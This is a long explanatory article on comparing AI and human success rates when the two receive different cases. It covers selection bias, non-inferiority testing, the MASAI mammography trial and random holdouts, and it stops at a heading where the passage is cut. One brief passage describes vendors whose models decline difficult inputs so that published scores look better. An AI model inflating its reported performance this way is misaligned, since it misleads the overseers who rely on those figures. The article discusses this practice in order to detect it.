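# Measuring whether AI handles cases no worse than humans when the two receive different cases

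## Why success rates on AI-handled and human-handled cases cannot be compared directly

Many organisations now divide cases between an AI system and human staff. For example, a bank's chatbot answers most customers and passes the rest to an employee, or a hospital lets software diagnose some patients and leaves the others to doctors. Comparing the two success rates does not reliably show whether the AI handles its cases at least as well as people would have, because the two groups of cases usually differ before anyone starts work on them. This difference can make the AI look much better or much worse than it is.

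The chief technology officer of the online bank Lunar told Andersen (2026), in *Kunderna gillar AI:s bemötande bättre än det mänskliga* ("Customers like the AI's manner better than the human one"), that 80% of customer sessions end without escalation to a human. He said 70% of those sessions get the top rating, a higher share than when humans answered everything. But the earlier human ratings also covered the kinds of sessions that the AI now hands over, about a fifth of the total. If those sessions are more difficult, excluding them would have raised the staff's ratings too.

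### Who gets which case

A *routing rule* decides whether a case goes to the AI or to a human. It can be a score with a cutoff, a list of eligible topics, or somebody's judgment. *AI-kept* cases stay with the AI from start to finish. *Escalated* cases go to a human, either immediately or after the AI has started on them.

A "deferring system" is a model that can hand a prediction over to a human expert. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) defines the rule for assigning cases as a function that takes a case's recorded features and returns 0 if the model answers and 1 if the human does. Most designs first compute a reject score, which estimates whether the human is more likely than the model to be right, and hand over every case whose score reaches a threshold. An operator who wants the AI to keep 90% of the cases sets the threshold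 at the 90th percentile of the scores. Because the score is meant to select cases where the human has an advantage, the two groups of cases differ by design.

In a working service, cases may be sorted between AI and humans in several stages. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied customer service chats on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, in August 2024. Alibaba labelled chats about standardised problems as eligible for the AI and reserved all others for humans; only 5.8% of the 680,676 chats were eligible. The AI took on 11,069 of the eligible chats with a worker supervising, and finished 35.0% of them alone. A monitoring algorithm escalated 44.1% because the request went beyond the AI's abilities, and another 8.6% because the customer showed frustration or doubt. In the remaining 12.3%, the supervising worker stepped in unprompted,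 often at an early sign of trouble. The AI therefore kept only chats that passed the topic filter, triggered neither kind of automatic escalation, and did not lead the worker to step in.

### Two potential outcomes, one of them missing

Statisticians describe this problem using *potential outcomes*, a notation that Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1923 and Donald Rubin developed in the 1970s. Each case has two potential outcomes, Y(AI) if the AI handles it and Y(human) if a human does. For a refund request, each might be 1 if that handler would settle the request and 0 otherwise. The effect of giving the request to the AI rather than a human is Y(AI) − Y(human). Nobody can observe this difference, because only one of the two handles the request. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (Ding, 2023) describes a table with one row per case and one column per potential outcome, in which the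 data fill exactly half the cells.

Even if the same customer writes again next week and reaches a human, the two cases cannot be compared directly. Ding treats one person at two times as two separate units, since a headache that went away after an aspirin might have gone away without it.

The notation also assumes that one case's result does not depend on whether other cases went to the AI or to a human, which is doubtful if the AI frees up staff time. It further assumes that "a human" is specifically defined, since a veteran and a new hire would produce different values of Y(human). Even if both assumptions hold, the effect on a single case cannot be measured, but it may be possible to estimate the average effect over a group of cases.

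### A service with 10,000 cases

Suppose a service receives 10,000 cases, 8,000 of them easy and 2,000 hard. The AI handles most of the easy cases and a few of the hard ones, and humans handle the rest.

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-kept | 7,000 | 200 | 7,200 |
| Escalated | 1,000 | 1,800 | 2,800 |
| AI success rate | 92% | 50% | 90.8% on the 7,200 AI-kept cases |
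| Human success rate | 95% | 70% | 78.9% on the 2,800 escalated cases |

The AI succeeds on 6,440 easy cases and 100 hard ones, for a total of 6,540 out of 7,200 (90.8%). The humans succeed on 950 easy cases and 1,260 hard ones, for a total of 2,210 out of 2,800 (78.9%). The AI is 3 points worse than the humans on easy cases and 20 points worse on hard ones, but a manager who knows only the two totals will conclude that it leads by 11.9 points.

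Lunar's comparison, with humans who once handled every case, would also mislead the manager. Humans handling all 10,000 cases would succeed on 90.0%, so the AI's 90.8% on the cases it kept would still be slightly higher.

The same reversal occurs in real data. Ding goes through a 1986 comparison of two treatments for kidney stones, open surgery and a small puncture. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of patients and the puncture in 83%. Yet open surgery did better both among patients with small stones, by 93% to 87%, and among patients with large stones, by 73% to 69%. The puncture had the higher overall rate because doctors used it mostly on the milder cases. Open surgery went to 77% of the patients with large stones, but only 24% of those with small ones.

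This is Simpson's paradox, which affects only the comparison of raw rates. The true effect on a mixed group is a weighted average of the effects on its parts. An AI that does 3 points worse than humans on easy cases and 20 points worse on hard ones must do between 3 and 20 points worse on any mixture of the two, so its 11.9-point lead in raw success rates cannot be an effect of the AI.

### What the observed gap consists of

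A short derivation shows where the 11.9 points come from. Write E for an average, A for the AI-kept cases and H for the cases that humans handled. The observed gap is

$$E[Y(\text{AI}) \mid A] - E[Y(\text{human}) \mid H].$$

Now subtract and add one more quantity, $E[Y(\text{human}) \mid A]$, the success rate that humans would have reached on exactly the cases the AI kept. The total does not change, but it falls into two parts:

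$$\underbrace{E[Y(\text{AI}) \mid A] - E[Y(\text{human}) \mid A]}_{\text{effect on AI-kept cases}} + \underbrace{E[Y(\text{human}) \mid A] - E[Y(\text{human}) \mid H]}_{\text{selection bias}}$$

In the example, humans would have succeeded on 6,650 of the AI's 7,000 easy cases and 140 of its 200 hard ones, for a total of 6,790 out of 7,200, or 94.3%. The effect on AI-kept cases is 90.8 − 94.3 = −3.5 points, and the selection bias is 94.3 − 78.9 = +15.4 points. These add up to the 11.9-point difference in the records.

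The service wanted to know the effect on the cases the AI kept. The effect on all 10,000 cases would be a different figure, and choosing between such questions is part of setting the standard. Among the AI-kept cases, 250 failed that would have succeeded with a human. Selection bias is the difference between how humans would do on the AI's cases and how they do on their own, so it does not reflect the AI's skill. It is large here because 97% of the AI-kept cases are easy, compared with only 36% of the escalated ones.

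The 94.3% is the rate at which humans would have succeeded on the cases the AI kept. No human worked on those cases, so this rate cannot be found in the records. It enters the two parts of the gap with opposite signs, so the records determine the sum of the parts but not the size of each. If humans would have succeeded on only 85% of the AI-kept cases, the recorded totals would be the same, but the AI would be 5.8 points better than humans and selection bias would account for the other 6.1 points. Ten million records of the same kind would measure the 90.8% and the 78.9% more precisely, but the human rate on AI-kept cases would still be unknown.

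The AI's results on cases that humans took are sometimes easy to obtain. Palomba and colleagues note that if calling the model costs little and has no side effects, its developers can run it on the escalated cases afterwards. They do not assume that human predictions exist for the cases assigned to the model. Running the model on the escalated cases shows what escalation achieved there, but not whether the AI did no worse than a human on the cases it kept.

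### When the bias runs against the AI

The AI may instead get the harder cases. Suppose staff choose first and keep 7,000 easy cases and 200 hard ones, leaving the AI with 1,000 easy cases and 1,800 hard ones. The AI now succeeds on 65.0% of its cases and the humans on 94.3% of theirs, a gap of 29.3 points. The AI does 13.9 points worse than humans would have done on the cases it received. The other 15.4 points are selection bias, which now works against the AI. An AI that succeeded on 97% of easy cases and 75% of hard ones would beat the humans on both kinds and still trail by 11.4 points overall. Open surgery for kidney stones likewise had the higher success rate on both easy and hard cases but the lower rate overall.

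Staff have a motive to pick the easier cases when their pay depends on how many they close. Alibaba's chat workers, for example, earn a piece rate, though Wang and colleagues report that an eligible chat counted towards a worker's pay whether the AI or the worker handled it, which should weaken the motive there. An evaluator who does not know how cases were routed therefore cannot treat the raw gap in success rates even as an upper limit on the AI's quality.

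### Why the grounds for routing matter

How much an evaluator can correct for selection bias depends on why each case went to the AI or to a human, and on whether anyone recorded the reasons.

If the routing rule uses only information that the service stores, an analyst can try to compare the AI and humans on similar cases. Suppose the records in the example label each case as easy or hard, and nothing else influenced the routing. The humans' 95% success rate on their own 1,000 easy cases is then a fair estimate of how they would have done on the AI's 7,000 easy cases, as is their 70% rate for the AI's hard cases. Weighting the two rates by the AI's mix of cases gives an estimated human success rate of 94.3% on the AI's cases.

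*An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) names the two conditions that allow this step. *Ignorability* means that among cases with the same recorded features, the choice of handler is unrelated to the potential outcomes. *Overlap* means that every kind of case has some chance of going to the AI and some chance of going to a human. The example has overlap, since 87.5% of the easy cases and 10% of the hard ones stay with the AI. If the AI kept every easy case and escalated every hard one, humans would handle no easy cases, and the analyst would have no human success rate on those cases to weight.

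Ding notes that a strict cutoff on a recorded score satisfies ignorability automatically, because the score alone determines who handles the case. It also violates overlap by definition, because AI and humans never handle cases with the same score. Adjustment is then useless, and the evaluator has to compare cases just above and just below the cutoff. The two conditions also tend to conflict more generally. Recording more features makes ignorability more plausible, but it also makes the handler easier to predict, which reduces overlap.

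A supervisor may take over a chat because something in the customer's tone worries her, but the data won't record that reason. If she takes the more awkward of the chats classed as easy, the humans' success rate on "easy" chats will be lower than it would have been on the easy chats left to the AI, and the weighted comparison will still make the AI look too good. Taobao's supervisors used this kind of unrecorded judgment when they took over 12.3% of chats on their own initiative, as did radiologists in a large German mammography study, who decided case by case whether to use the AI software.

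Ding uses a simulation of 500 patients to show how far private knowledge can distort a comparison. The treatment lowers a patient's outcome by about 0.5 on average. A "perfect doctor" knows each patient's individual effect and treats only those whom the treatment will not harm. The treated patients' average outcome is then 2.17 higher than that of the untreated patients. When a doctor without this knowledge flips a coin instead, the difference is −0.55, close to the true average effect. Under Ding's formulas, the perfect doctor's expected gap is 2.29, of which 0.64 is a real benefit to the patients treated and 1.65 is selection bias, because those patients would have done well anyway. No real doctor or supervisor knows this much, but partial knowledge pushes in the same direction. Adjusting for recorded features cannot remove this bias. The evaluator has to send some cases to humans at random,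 have the AI and humans handle the same cases, or accept a range of possible answers instead of a single number.

In many services, customers choose whether to use a chatbot or contact a human. *Customer Service Operations* (2026) models this choice mathematically and combines two reasons for avoiding the chatbot. Some people dislike dealing with an algorithm. Others may be put off because chatbots often transfer customers to a human, with whom they have to start again. People with complicated problems have more reason to expect a transfer, so the chatbot probably receives simpler problems, from people who mind chatbots less. Both tendencies would raise its ratings regardless of how well it handles cases, and services seldom have records of how complicated each problem was or how the customer felt about chatbots.

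Random routing is also harder to arrange here, because customers remain free to choose a different channel from the one the company assigns. The company can instead randomise which channel it offers first, which statisticians call an encouragement design. Comparing the two randomised groups then measures the effect of the *offer*. Estimating the effect of the AI itself requires further assumptions, and the estimate applies only to customers whose choice the offer changed, not to those who would use or avoid a chatbot regardless.

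## Setting the standard: which humans, which cases and how much worse is acceptable

Before a service can test whether its AI is "no worse than a human", somebody has to decide which cases to compare, which humans to use, what counts as success, and how large a shortfall is acceptable. These choices can determine whether the AI passes.

### Three comparisons from the same 10,000 cases

A *target comparison* is the exact difference an evaluator wants to estimate, defined by which handlers are compared, on which cases and on which outcome. The example service, with its 8,000 easy and 2,000 hard cases, allows at least three such comparisons.

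| Target comparison | With the AI | With humans only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 7,200 AI-kept cases | 90.8% | 94.3% | −3.5 points |
| All 10,000 cases, if the AI took everything | 83.6% | 90.0% | −6.4 points |
| The whole mixed service, 10,000 cases | 87.5% | 90.0% | −2.5 points |

If the AI handled every case, it would succeed on 7,360 easy cases and 1,000 hard ones, or 8,360 in total. The mixed service succeeds on 8,750 cases, of which the AI handles 6,540 and humans handle 2,210. Humans working alone would succeed on 9,000.

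Suppose the manager will accept a shortfall of up to 3 points. The 250 lost cases are 2.5% of all 10,000 cases, so the mixed service passes. But they are 3.5% of the 7,200 cases that the AI kept, so the AI fails on those cases.

The right figure depends on the decision. If the manager is deciding whether to give the AI's current cases back to staff, it is −3.5. If she is thinking of closing the human team, it is −6.4, because the AI would then also get the hard cases it now escalates. If she is choosing between the whole arrangement and going back to having humans handle every case, it is −2.5.

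### The non-inferiority test

The usual test comes from drug trials. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US drug regulator, describes it in detail. Write D for the AI's true success rate minus the humans' true success rate on the chosen cases. The *non-inferiority margin*, M, is the largest shortfall that is still acceptable. The two hypotheses are

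$$H_0: D \le -M \qquad\text{and}\qquad H_1: D > -M.$$

The evaluator starts by assuming H₀, that the AI is unacceptably worse, and drops this assumption only if the data contradict it. She fixes M before seeing any results. She then collects outcomes from two comparable groups of cases and calculates the observed difference d with its 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data:

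$$d \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_{AI}(1-p_{AI})}{n_{AI}}+\frac{p_H(1-p_H)}{n_H}}$$

Here p is each group's observed success rate and n is its number of cases. The AI passes if the whole interval lies above −M. An AI whose true shortfall is exactly M has a 2.5% chance of passing.

The formula's result does not show whether the groups are comparable. For the raw totals in the example, the interval runs from about 10 to 14 points in the AI's favour, so the AI would pass whatever margin was chosen.

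Four invented results show how the test works with a 3-point margin when the groups are comparable:

| Cases per group | AI | Humans | Difference (95% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 94% | −4.0 (−11.5 to +3.5) | Non-inferiority not shown |
| 2,000 | 94% | 94% | 0.0 (−1.5 to +1.5) | Non-inferior |
| 20,000 | 93% | 94% | −1.0 (−1.5 to −0.5) | Non-inferior, but worse |
| 2,000 | 88% | 94% | −6.0 (−7.8 to −4.2) | Worse by more than the margin |

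With 100 cases per group, there is "no significant difference" between the AI and the humans because the interval includes zero, but the interval also includes a shortfall of 11 points. Such a result may only mean that the study was small, though people often read it as proof that two options are equally good. If "no significant difference" were the standard, a company could get almost any AI to pass by testing it on very few cases.

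With 20,000 cases per group, the AI passes even though it is clearly worse than the humans. The FDA lists this among the possible results of a drug trial. "Non-inferior" therefore means "not worse by more than M". A service that accepts a slightly worse version several times in a row can end up much worse than when it started.

### How many cases the test needs

The approximate number of cases needed in each group is

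$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_{AI}(1-p_{AI})+p_H(1-p_H)\,]}{(M+D)^2}.$$

The 1.96 comes from the two-sided 95% interval. The 0.84 gives 80% power, so an AI whose true difference is D has an 80% chance of passing.

Suppose the AI and the humans both truly succeed on 94% of cases, so D is zero. The numerator is then 7.85 × 0.1128, or about 0.885. With a 3-point margin, the evaluator divides this by 0.03² and gets 984 cases per group. With a 1-point margin, she needs about 8,850 per group, because a margin one-third as wide requires nine times as many cases.

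The number of cases needed also depends on the AI's true success rate. If the AI succeeds on 93% of cases rather than 94%, the 3-point test needs about 2,400 cases per group, and if it succeeds on 95%, about 510 are enough. An AI that is truly 3.5 points worse than humans is unlikely to pass at any sample size, and adding cases makes it more likely to fail.

### Choosing the margin

The FDA uses two limits. The first, M1, is the entire benefit of the existing treatment over a placebo. A new drug that loses all of it is no better than a placebo, so the margin can never be larger than M1. The second, M2, is the largest loss of benefit that doctors would accept, and it is usually smaller. For example, earlier trials showed that the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase lowered the death rate after a heart attack by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower confidence limit of 2.1. The FDA decided that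 a new drug, reteplase, had to keep at least half of the 2.1 points, so its trial had to rule out a death rate 1.05 points higher than streptokinase's.

The same reasoning applies to a chatbot. Suppose 91% of customers with an easy problem would solve it on their own, and 95% solve it with a human's help. Human help then adds 4 percentage points, so a chatbot that helped nobody could pass with a 5-point margin. A service that has never measured how much its staff help can't rule out passing such a chatbot.

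In its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), the European Medicines Agency wants sponsors to admit when a trial of feasible size cannot exclude a loss that matters to patients, rather than pick a margin the trial can meet. By that standard, a service that cares about a 1-point loss but has only 2,000 comparable cases should say that it cannot yet show non-inferiority instead of switching to a 3-point margin.

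The two regulators differ on whether other advantages justify a wider margin. The FDA allows one if the new drug has an important advantage, such as better safety. The European Medicines Agency does not accept a wider margin based on advantages that are only assumed when the trial is planned, and prefers to weigh advantages after the trial has demonstrated them. For AI, the advantages would typically be lower cost and faster answers. The European approach seems better here because it keeps the loss in quality visible. A manager can still decide that a 4-point loss is worth the savings, but she should not widen the margin to 5 points so that she can call the result non-inferior.

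The margin can also be absolute or relative. With a 94% success rate, an absolute margin of three points lets failures rise by half, from 6% to 9%, though three points may sound small. A relative margin of 20% more failures would let them rise only to 7.2%. Testing against that 1.2-point margin takes about 6,150 cases per group, compared with 984 for the three-point margin.

### Choosing the humans

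Suppose an AI succeeds on 93% of a set of cases. The average worker would succeed on 94% of them, the best workers on 97% and new hires on 90%. If the AI may be up to 3 percentage points worse and there is enough data, it passes against the average worker, fails against the best workers and beats the new hires.

When a company is deciding whether to replace staff, the sensible human baseline is the people who would otherwise get the cases, under their usual workload. The European Medicines Agency's advice to compare a new drug with the best available treatment applies only partly here, because every patient can usually get the best drug, but a company's best worker cannot take 7,200 cases. The best workers are the right comparison if the company could send these cases to them, for instance because the cases are few and serious.

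Sometimes the existing standard is more than one person. European breast screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) cites an earlier meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. An AI that matched one radiologist could therefore be worse than the programme it replaced.

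Other evaluations have no human comparison group. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which an AI screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking its answers. It reached 87.2% sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it caught) and 90.7% specificity (the share of healthy patients it cleared), which met targets set in advance with the FDA. A fixed target is easier to test against, but meeting it does not show that the AI did as well as specialists would have on the same patients.

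### Choosing the outcome

The outcome has to mean the same thing for the AI and the human. The bank Lunar, for example, reported a figure for sessions that ended without escalation, which has no equivalent for a human who has no one to escalate to. An outcome that works for both is whether the customer comes back with the same problem within two weeks.

Careless measurement helps a worse AI pass. Suppose the people who check the example's AI-kept cases label one in ten wrongly, at random and equally for both handlers. A true success rate p is then recorded as 0.1 + 0.8p, and the AI's 3.5-point shortfall shrinks to 2.8 points. With enough cases, an AI that should fail the 3-point test will pass. The FDA warns about this kind of error. Sloppy measurement makes it harder for a company to show that a new drug is *better*, but it can help the company pass a non-inferiority trial.

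### How escalation makes the test easier to pass

When an AI escalates many cases, humans do much of the work on both sides of a whole-service comparison. If staff do as well on the escalated cases as they would have done without the AI, the difference for the whole service is simply

$$D_{service} = s \times D_{kept},$$

where s is the share of cases the AI keeps. In the example this is 0.72 × −3.5 = −2.5.

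With a 3-point margin for the whole service, an AI that keeps 72% of cases can be up to 4.2 points worse than humans on those cases. On Taobao the AI finished 35.0% of its chats alone, so the same margin would let it be up to 8.6 points worse on those chats. An AI that kept 10% of cases could be almost 30 points worse and still pass. A cautious routing rule may be good for customers, but it makes the test a weak check on the AI itself.

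Drug trials have a similar problem when patients switch from the new drug to the old one. Researchers usually analyse all patients in the group they were assigned to, whatever they took later. The European Medicines Agency advises against this in non-inferiority trials when patients switch to the old drug, because it can make the two drugs look more alike than they are.

Dropping the escalated cases would be no better, because the AI would then be judged on mostly easy cases and the humans on the full mix, which was the flaw in Lunar's comparison.

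One solution is to shrink the margin in proportion to the share of cases the AI keeps. If the manager will accept at most 3 points on AI-kept cases, and the AI keeps 72%, the margin for the whole service should be 2.2 points. The mixed service, at −2.5, then correctly fails. However, the test needs many more cases when the AI keeps few. At a 10% share, the margin becomes 0.3 points, and with 94% success in both groups, the test needs about 98,000 cases per group.

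The other solution is to apply the routing rule to both groups and compare only the cases that would stay with the AI. This works if cases are routed before anyone starts on them, but it does not work directly if escalation depends on how a conversation with the AI goes, since there was no such conversation in the human group.

### The Swedish MASAI trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) compared two whole pathways for reading mammograms. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Only 172 of the women who came for screening opted out.

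In the standard group, two radiologists read each examination, and the second could see the first one's assessment. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored below 10, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists saw the score, and for scores of 8 and above they could also turn on marks showing suspicious areas. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 7.2% of examinations in the AI group scored 10.

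The same 16 radiologists read examinations for both groups. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's examinations to read, which kept the better readers from ending up mostly in one group. But only those with more than two years' experience could do the single readings, which excluded one of the 16.

The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The margin allowed at most 20% more interval cancers, and AI-supported screening passed because the top of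 the interval was below 1.20.

The trial passed narrowly. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the comparison group, and a standard calculation from these counts reproduces the published confidence interval. With 84 in the AI group, the upper limit would have been 1.21 and the trial would have failed. A tie at 93 would also have failed, with an upper limit of about 1.33, because there were so few interval cancers even among more than 100,000 women.

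The university's page is headlined "Fewer missed cancer cases". The counts were lower, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the reduction as 0.21 per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

Lång and colleagues set the 20% margin, about 0.35 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women, by weighing interval cancers against the radiologists' workload. We can check it against the FDA's upper limit on margins by estimating how many interval cancers would be added by dropping the second radiologist without using AI. If double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, and only some of these would have surfaced within two years, the increase could be below 0.35 per 1,000. In that case, even an AI that contributed nothing might have met the margin.

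The trial's other results make that unlikely. Hernström and colleagues report that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group, a 29% increase that removing a reader would not by itself produce. The two groups had almost the same number of false alarms (772 with AI and 765 without), and the AI group had 44.2% fewer readings.

The value of the extra detections is less clear. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have surfaced within two years. Some may have been slow-growing cancers that were worth catching early, and others may never have caused harm. Reassuringly, most were small invasive cancers, and the trial found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. But as Sánchez points out,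 none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI is good evidence for a clinic deciding whether to adopt this whole pathway with similar radiologists and equipment. It does not show how well the AI would read mammograms on its own, because it had no AI-kept cases. At least one radiologist read every examination, and radiologists made every decision to recall a woman for further tests.

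An interim analysis of the first 80,000 women hints at how the AI might perform alone. Lång and colleagues report that 30,464 examinations in the AI group scored between 1 and 7, and that radiologists found cancer in six of these women. If the AI had cleared all these examinations without a radiologist reading them, screening would have missed six of the group's 244 detected cancers, and radiologists would have had about three-quarters fewer examinations to read. But the radiologists knew the scores were low, and the trial's designers expected this to make them recall fewer women. Radiologists who did not know the scores might have found more cancers.

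The AI flagged 490 examinations as extra high risk, and radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled 189, of whom 136 had cancer. Recalling every woman the AI flagged would have added 301 recalls to the group's total of 861.

Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, provides more direct evidence because it tested AI and radiologists on the same examinations. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, reports that the AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.04, which met the trial's standard for non-inferiority. When the AI scored an examination above a threshold, two radiologists still made the final decision together on whether to recall the woman.

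## Sending a random share of cases to humans

The most direct way to find the missing human success rate on cases the AI keeps is to give humans a random sample of those cases. Chance alone then determines who handles each case, so the two groups of cases differ only by chance, even in things nobody recorded. The confidence interval allows for these differences.

### Storing the routing decision first

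A *random holdout* is a random share of the cases the AI would have handled, sent to humans instead. The service first runs its routing rule on every case and stores the decision. It then makes a random draw for each case the rule gives to the AI, sending, say, one in twenty to a human. The service stores the result of each draw and the probability it used, and later measures outcomes the same way for both groups.

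Suppose the example service skipped the first step and gave staff a random 5% of all 10,000 cases. The rule would have escalated about 140 of those 500 cases. The staff would succeed on 90.0% of the 500, and the AI's 90.8% on its own cases would again look slightly better. If the service has stored the rule's decision for every case, an analyst can drop the 140 and compare staff with the AI only on cases the rule would have left to the AI.

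The analyst should keep each case in the group it was randomly assigned to, whoever ended up handling it. If staff pass the awkward cases assigned to humans back to the AI, and the analyst moves those cases to the AI's group, selection bias returns. When the AI can hand a case to a human partway through, the comparison measures the effect of *starting* with the AI. Randomizing by customer is also better than randomizing by message, because somebody who writes three times about the same problem then stays in one group.

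A company can also randomise workers, whole sites or time periods instead of cases. Alibaba randomised workers in the trial that Wang and colleagues analysed.

### What a 5% holdout can settle

In the example, a 5% holdout sends 360 of the 7,200 AI-kept cases to humans and leaves 6,840 with the AI. On average, the humans will succeed on 94.3% of their cases and the AI on 90.8%. The expected estimate is therefore −3.5 points, which is the true effect on AI-kept cases. The 95% interval runs from about −6.0 to −1.0.

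With a 3-point margin, the AI does not pass, because the interval includes shortfalls larger than 3 points. The interval also includes smaller shortfalls, so the data do not show that the AI is unacceptably worse. With a 7-point margin, the AI passes as non-inferior, because the whole interval lies above −7. But the whole interval also lies below zero, which shows that the AI is worse than the service's staff.

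A larger holdout narrows the interval:

| Share sent to humans | Human cases | Expected 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72 | −8.9 to +1.9 |
| 5% | 360 | −6.0 to −1.0 |
| 20% | 1,440 | −4.9 to −2.1 |
| 50% | 3,600 | −4.7 to −2.3 |

With a 5% holdout, more than 90% of the variance comes from the 360 human cases, so extra AI cases add almost no precision. Even a 50% holdout would not settle whether the AI is more than 3 points worse than humans, because the true shortfall of 3.5 points is so close to that margin. The service would need about 47,000 AI-kept cases, half of them sent to humans, before the expected interval excluded −3.

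### Giving some cases a higher chance of a human

A 5% holdout of the 7,200 cases includes only about 10 hard ones. The AI's 20-point shortfall on hard cases would be very hard to detect, because its interval would run from about −49 to +9 points. The service could instead send 4% of the easy cases and 40% of the hard ones to humans. Humans would still handle 360 cases, but 80 would be hard, which narrows the interval for hard cases to about −33 to −7 points.

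The analyst must now correct for the unequal probabilities. In the raw figures, the humans succeed on 266 of their 280 easy cases and 56 of their 80 hard ones, or 89.4% overall. The AI succeeds on 91.3% of the remaining cases. It appears to lead by about 2 points because the service deliberately gave humans more of the hard cases.

*Inverse-probability weighting* removes this distortion. Number the AI-kept cases from 1 to n. Let eᵢ be the probability that case i goes to a human, let Zᵢ be 1 if it does and 0 if it stays with the AI, and let Yᵢ be the observed result. The two success rates are then estimated by

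$$\hat p_H=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{Z_iY_i}{e_i}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat p_{AI}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(1-Z_i)Y_i}{1-e_i}.$$

Three cases show why this works:

- **A password reset that a human would settle, with a 4% chance of going to one.** It adds 1/0.04 = 25 to the human sum in 4% of draws and nothing in the rest, so it adds 1 on average.
- **A disputed bill that a human would settle, with a 40% chance.** It adds 2.5 in 40% of draws, which is also 1 on average.
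- **A complaint that a human would fail to settle.** It adds nothing in any draw.

On average the sum is 2, which is the number of these three cases that humans would have settled.

In the full example, each human success on an easy case counts 25 times and each one on a hard case counts 2.5 times. That gives 266 × 25 + 56 × 2.5 = 6,790 successes out of 7,200, or 94.3%. Weighting the AI's results by 1/0.96 for easy cases and 1/0.6 for hard ones gives 90.8%, so the difference is again −3.5 points.

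The estimate is unstable when e, the probability of sending a case to a human, is small. The password reset, with an e of 4%, contributes either 0 or 25 to the sum, although its true value is 1. For any case a human would settle, the variance of the contribution is (1 − e)/e, which is 1 when e is 50%, 19 when it is 5%, and 99 when it is 1%. With a 1% holdout, each case sent to a human counts as 100 cases, so one extra human failure lowers the estimated human success rate across the 7,200 cases by 1.4 points. If e is zero for some kind of case, humans never receive it, and weighting cannot correct for the missing data.

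The number of cases drawn also varies by chance. A 5% draw may send 400 cases to humans instead of 360, and the formula would then give a human success rate of about 105%. The usual fix is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of n, which gives an estimate of about 94%.

### Leaving some escalated cases with the AI

A service may also want to know whether its AI could handle the cases it now escalates to humans. If the AI labels X-rays, the service can run it on those cases afterwards. A chat with a customer cannot be replayed, so a chat service has to leave the AI to handle a random share of the cases it would otherwise escalate.

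In the example, the AI would keep 5% of the 2,800 escalated cases, or 140. It would succeed on about 65% of them, compared with 79% for the humans, so the experiment would result in about 20 fewer successes. The expected interval for the AI's success rate minus the humans' is about −22 to −6 percentage points.

Random assignment can do much more harm if a failure can injure somebody. A service should never send reports of chest pain or threats of suicide to the AI, for example, and should say that its result doesn't cover them. For cases that are risky but not dangerous, staff can check each AI answer before it goes out. This protects the customer, but the evaluator must then grade the AI's unedited draft, because the final outcome is partly the reviewer's work.

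The same difficulty arises when evaluating a model that may decline to answer. Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, define a model's *counterfactual score* as the average score it would get if it had to answer everything. They show that an outsider can estimate this score only if the model declines partly at random, so that every kind of input has some chance of getting an answer. If the model always declines a certain kind of input, the outsider's data would look the same however bad the model was at that kind.

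They also require ignorability. A model normally satisfies this because it has no access to the correct answer when it declines a case, as long as the test data was not used in its training.

In a simulation with 2,000 inputs per run, Choe and colleagues compared two such models. Model A would have been right on 86% of all inputs and model B on 74%. On the inputs that each model answered, A was right on 86% and B on 81%, so more than half of A's lead disappeared. Inverse-probability weighting gave intervals about 12 points wide for the difference between the models. A *doubly robust* estimator halved that width. Halving it by adding data would take about four times as many cases. The estimator predicts the score on every input from the input's features, then corrects the average prediction using the weighted errors on the inputs that the model answered. Intervals based on the predictions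 alone missed the true difference in 91% of runs, compared with 5% for the doubly robust intervals.

Choe and colleagues had to estimate the probabilities of declining from the data, but a service that does its own randomising knows them exactly. The service can therefore add a prediction model with little risk. A poor model will barely reduce the number of cases needed, but it won't bias the result in a large sample.

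A vendor may not want to randomise, since declining difficult inputs can improve its published figures. Choe and colleagues suggest that regulators require vendors to reveal the model's answer for an agreed share of the cases it declined. An auditor can then grade those answers without anyone acting on them.

Payment companies have a related problem, because they never learn whether a payment they blocked was fraudulent. Manapat's *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models* describes adding randomness to Stripe's live system to evaluate its current models and collect unbiased data for training new ones.

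### 67,000 job applications

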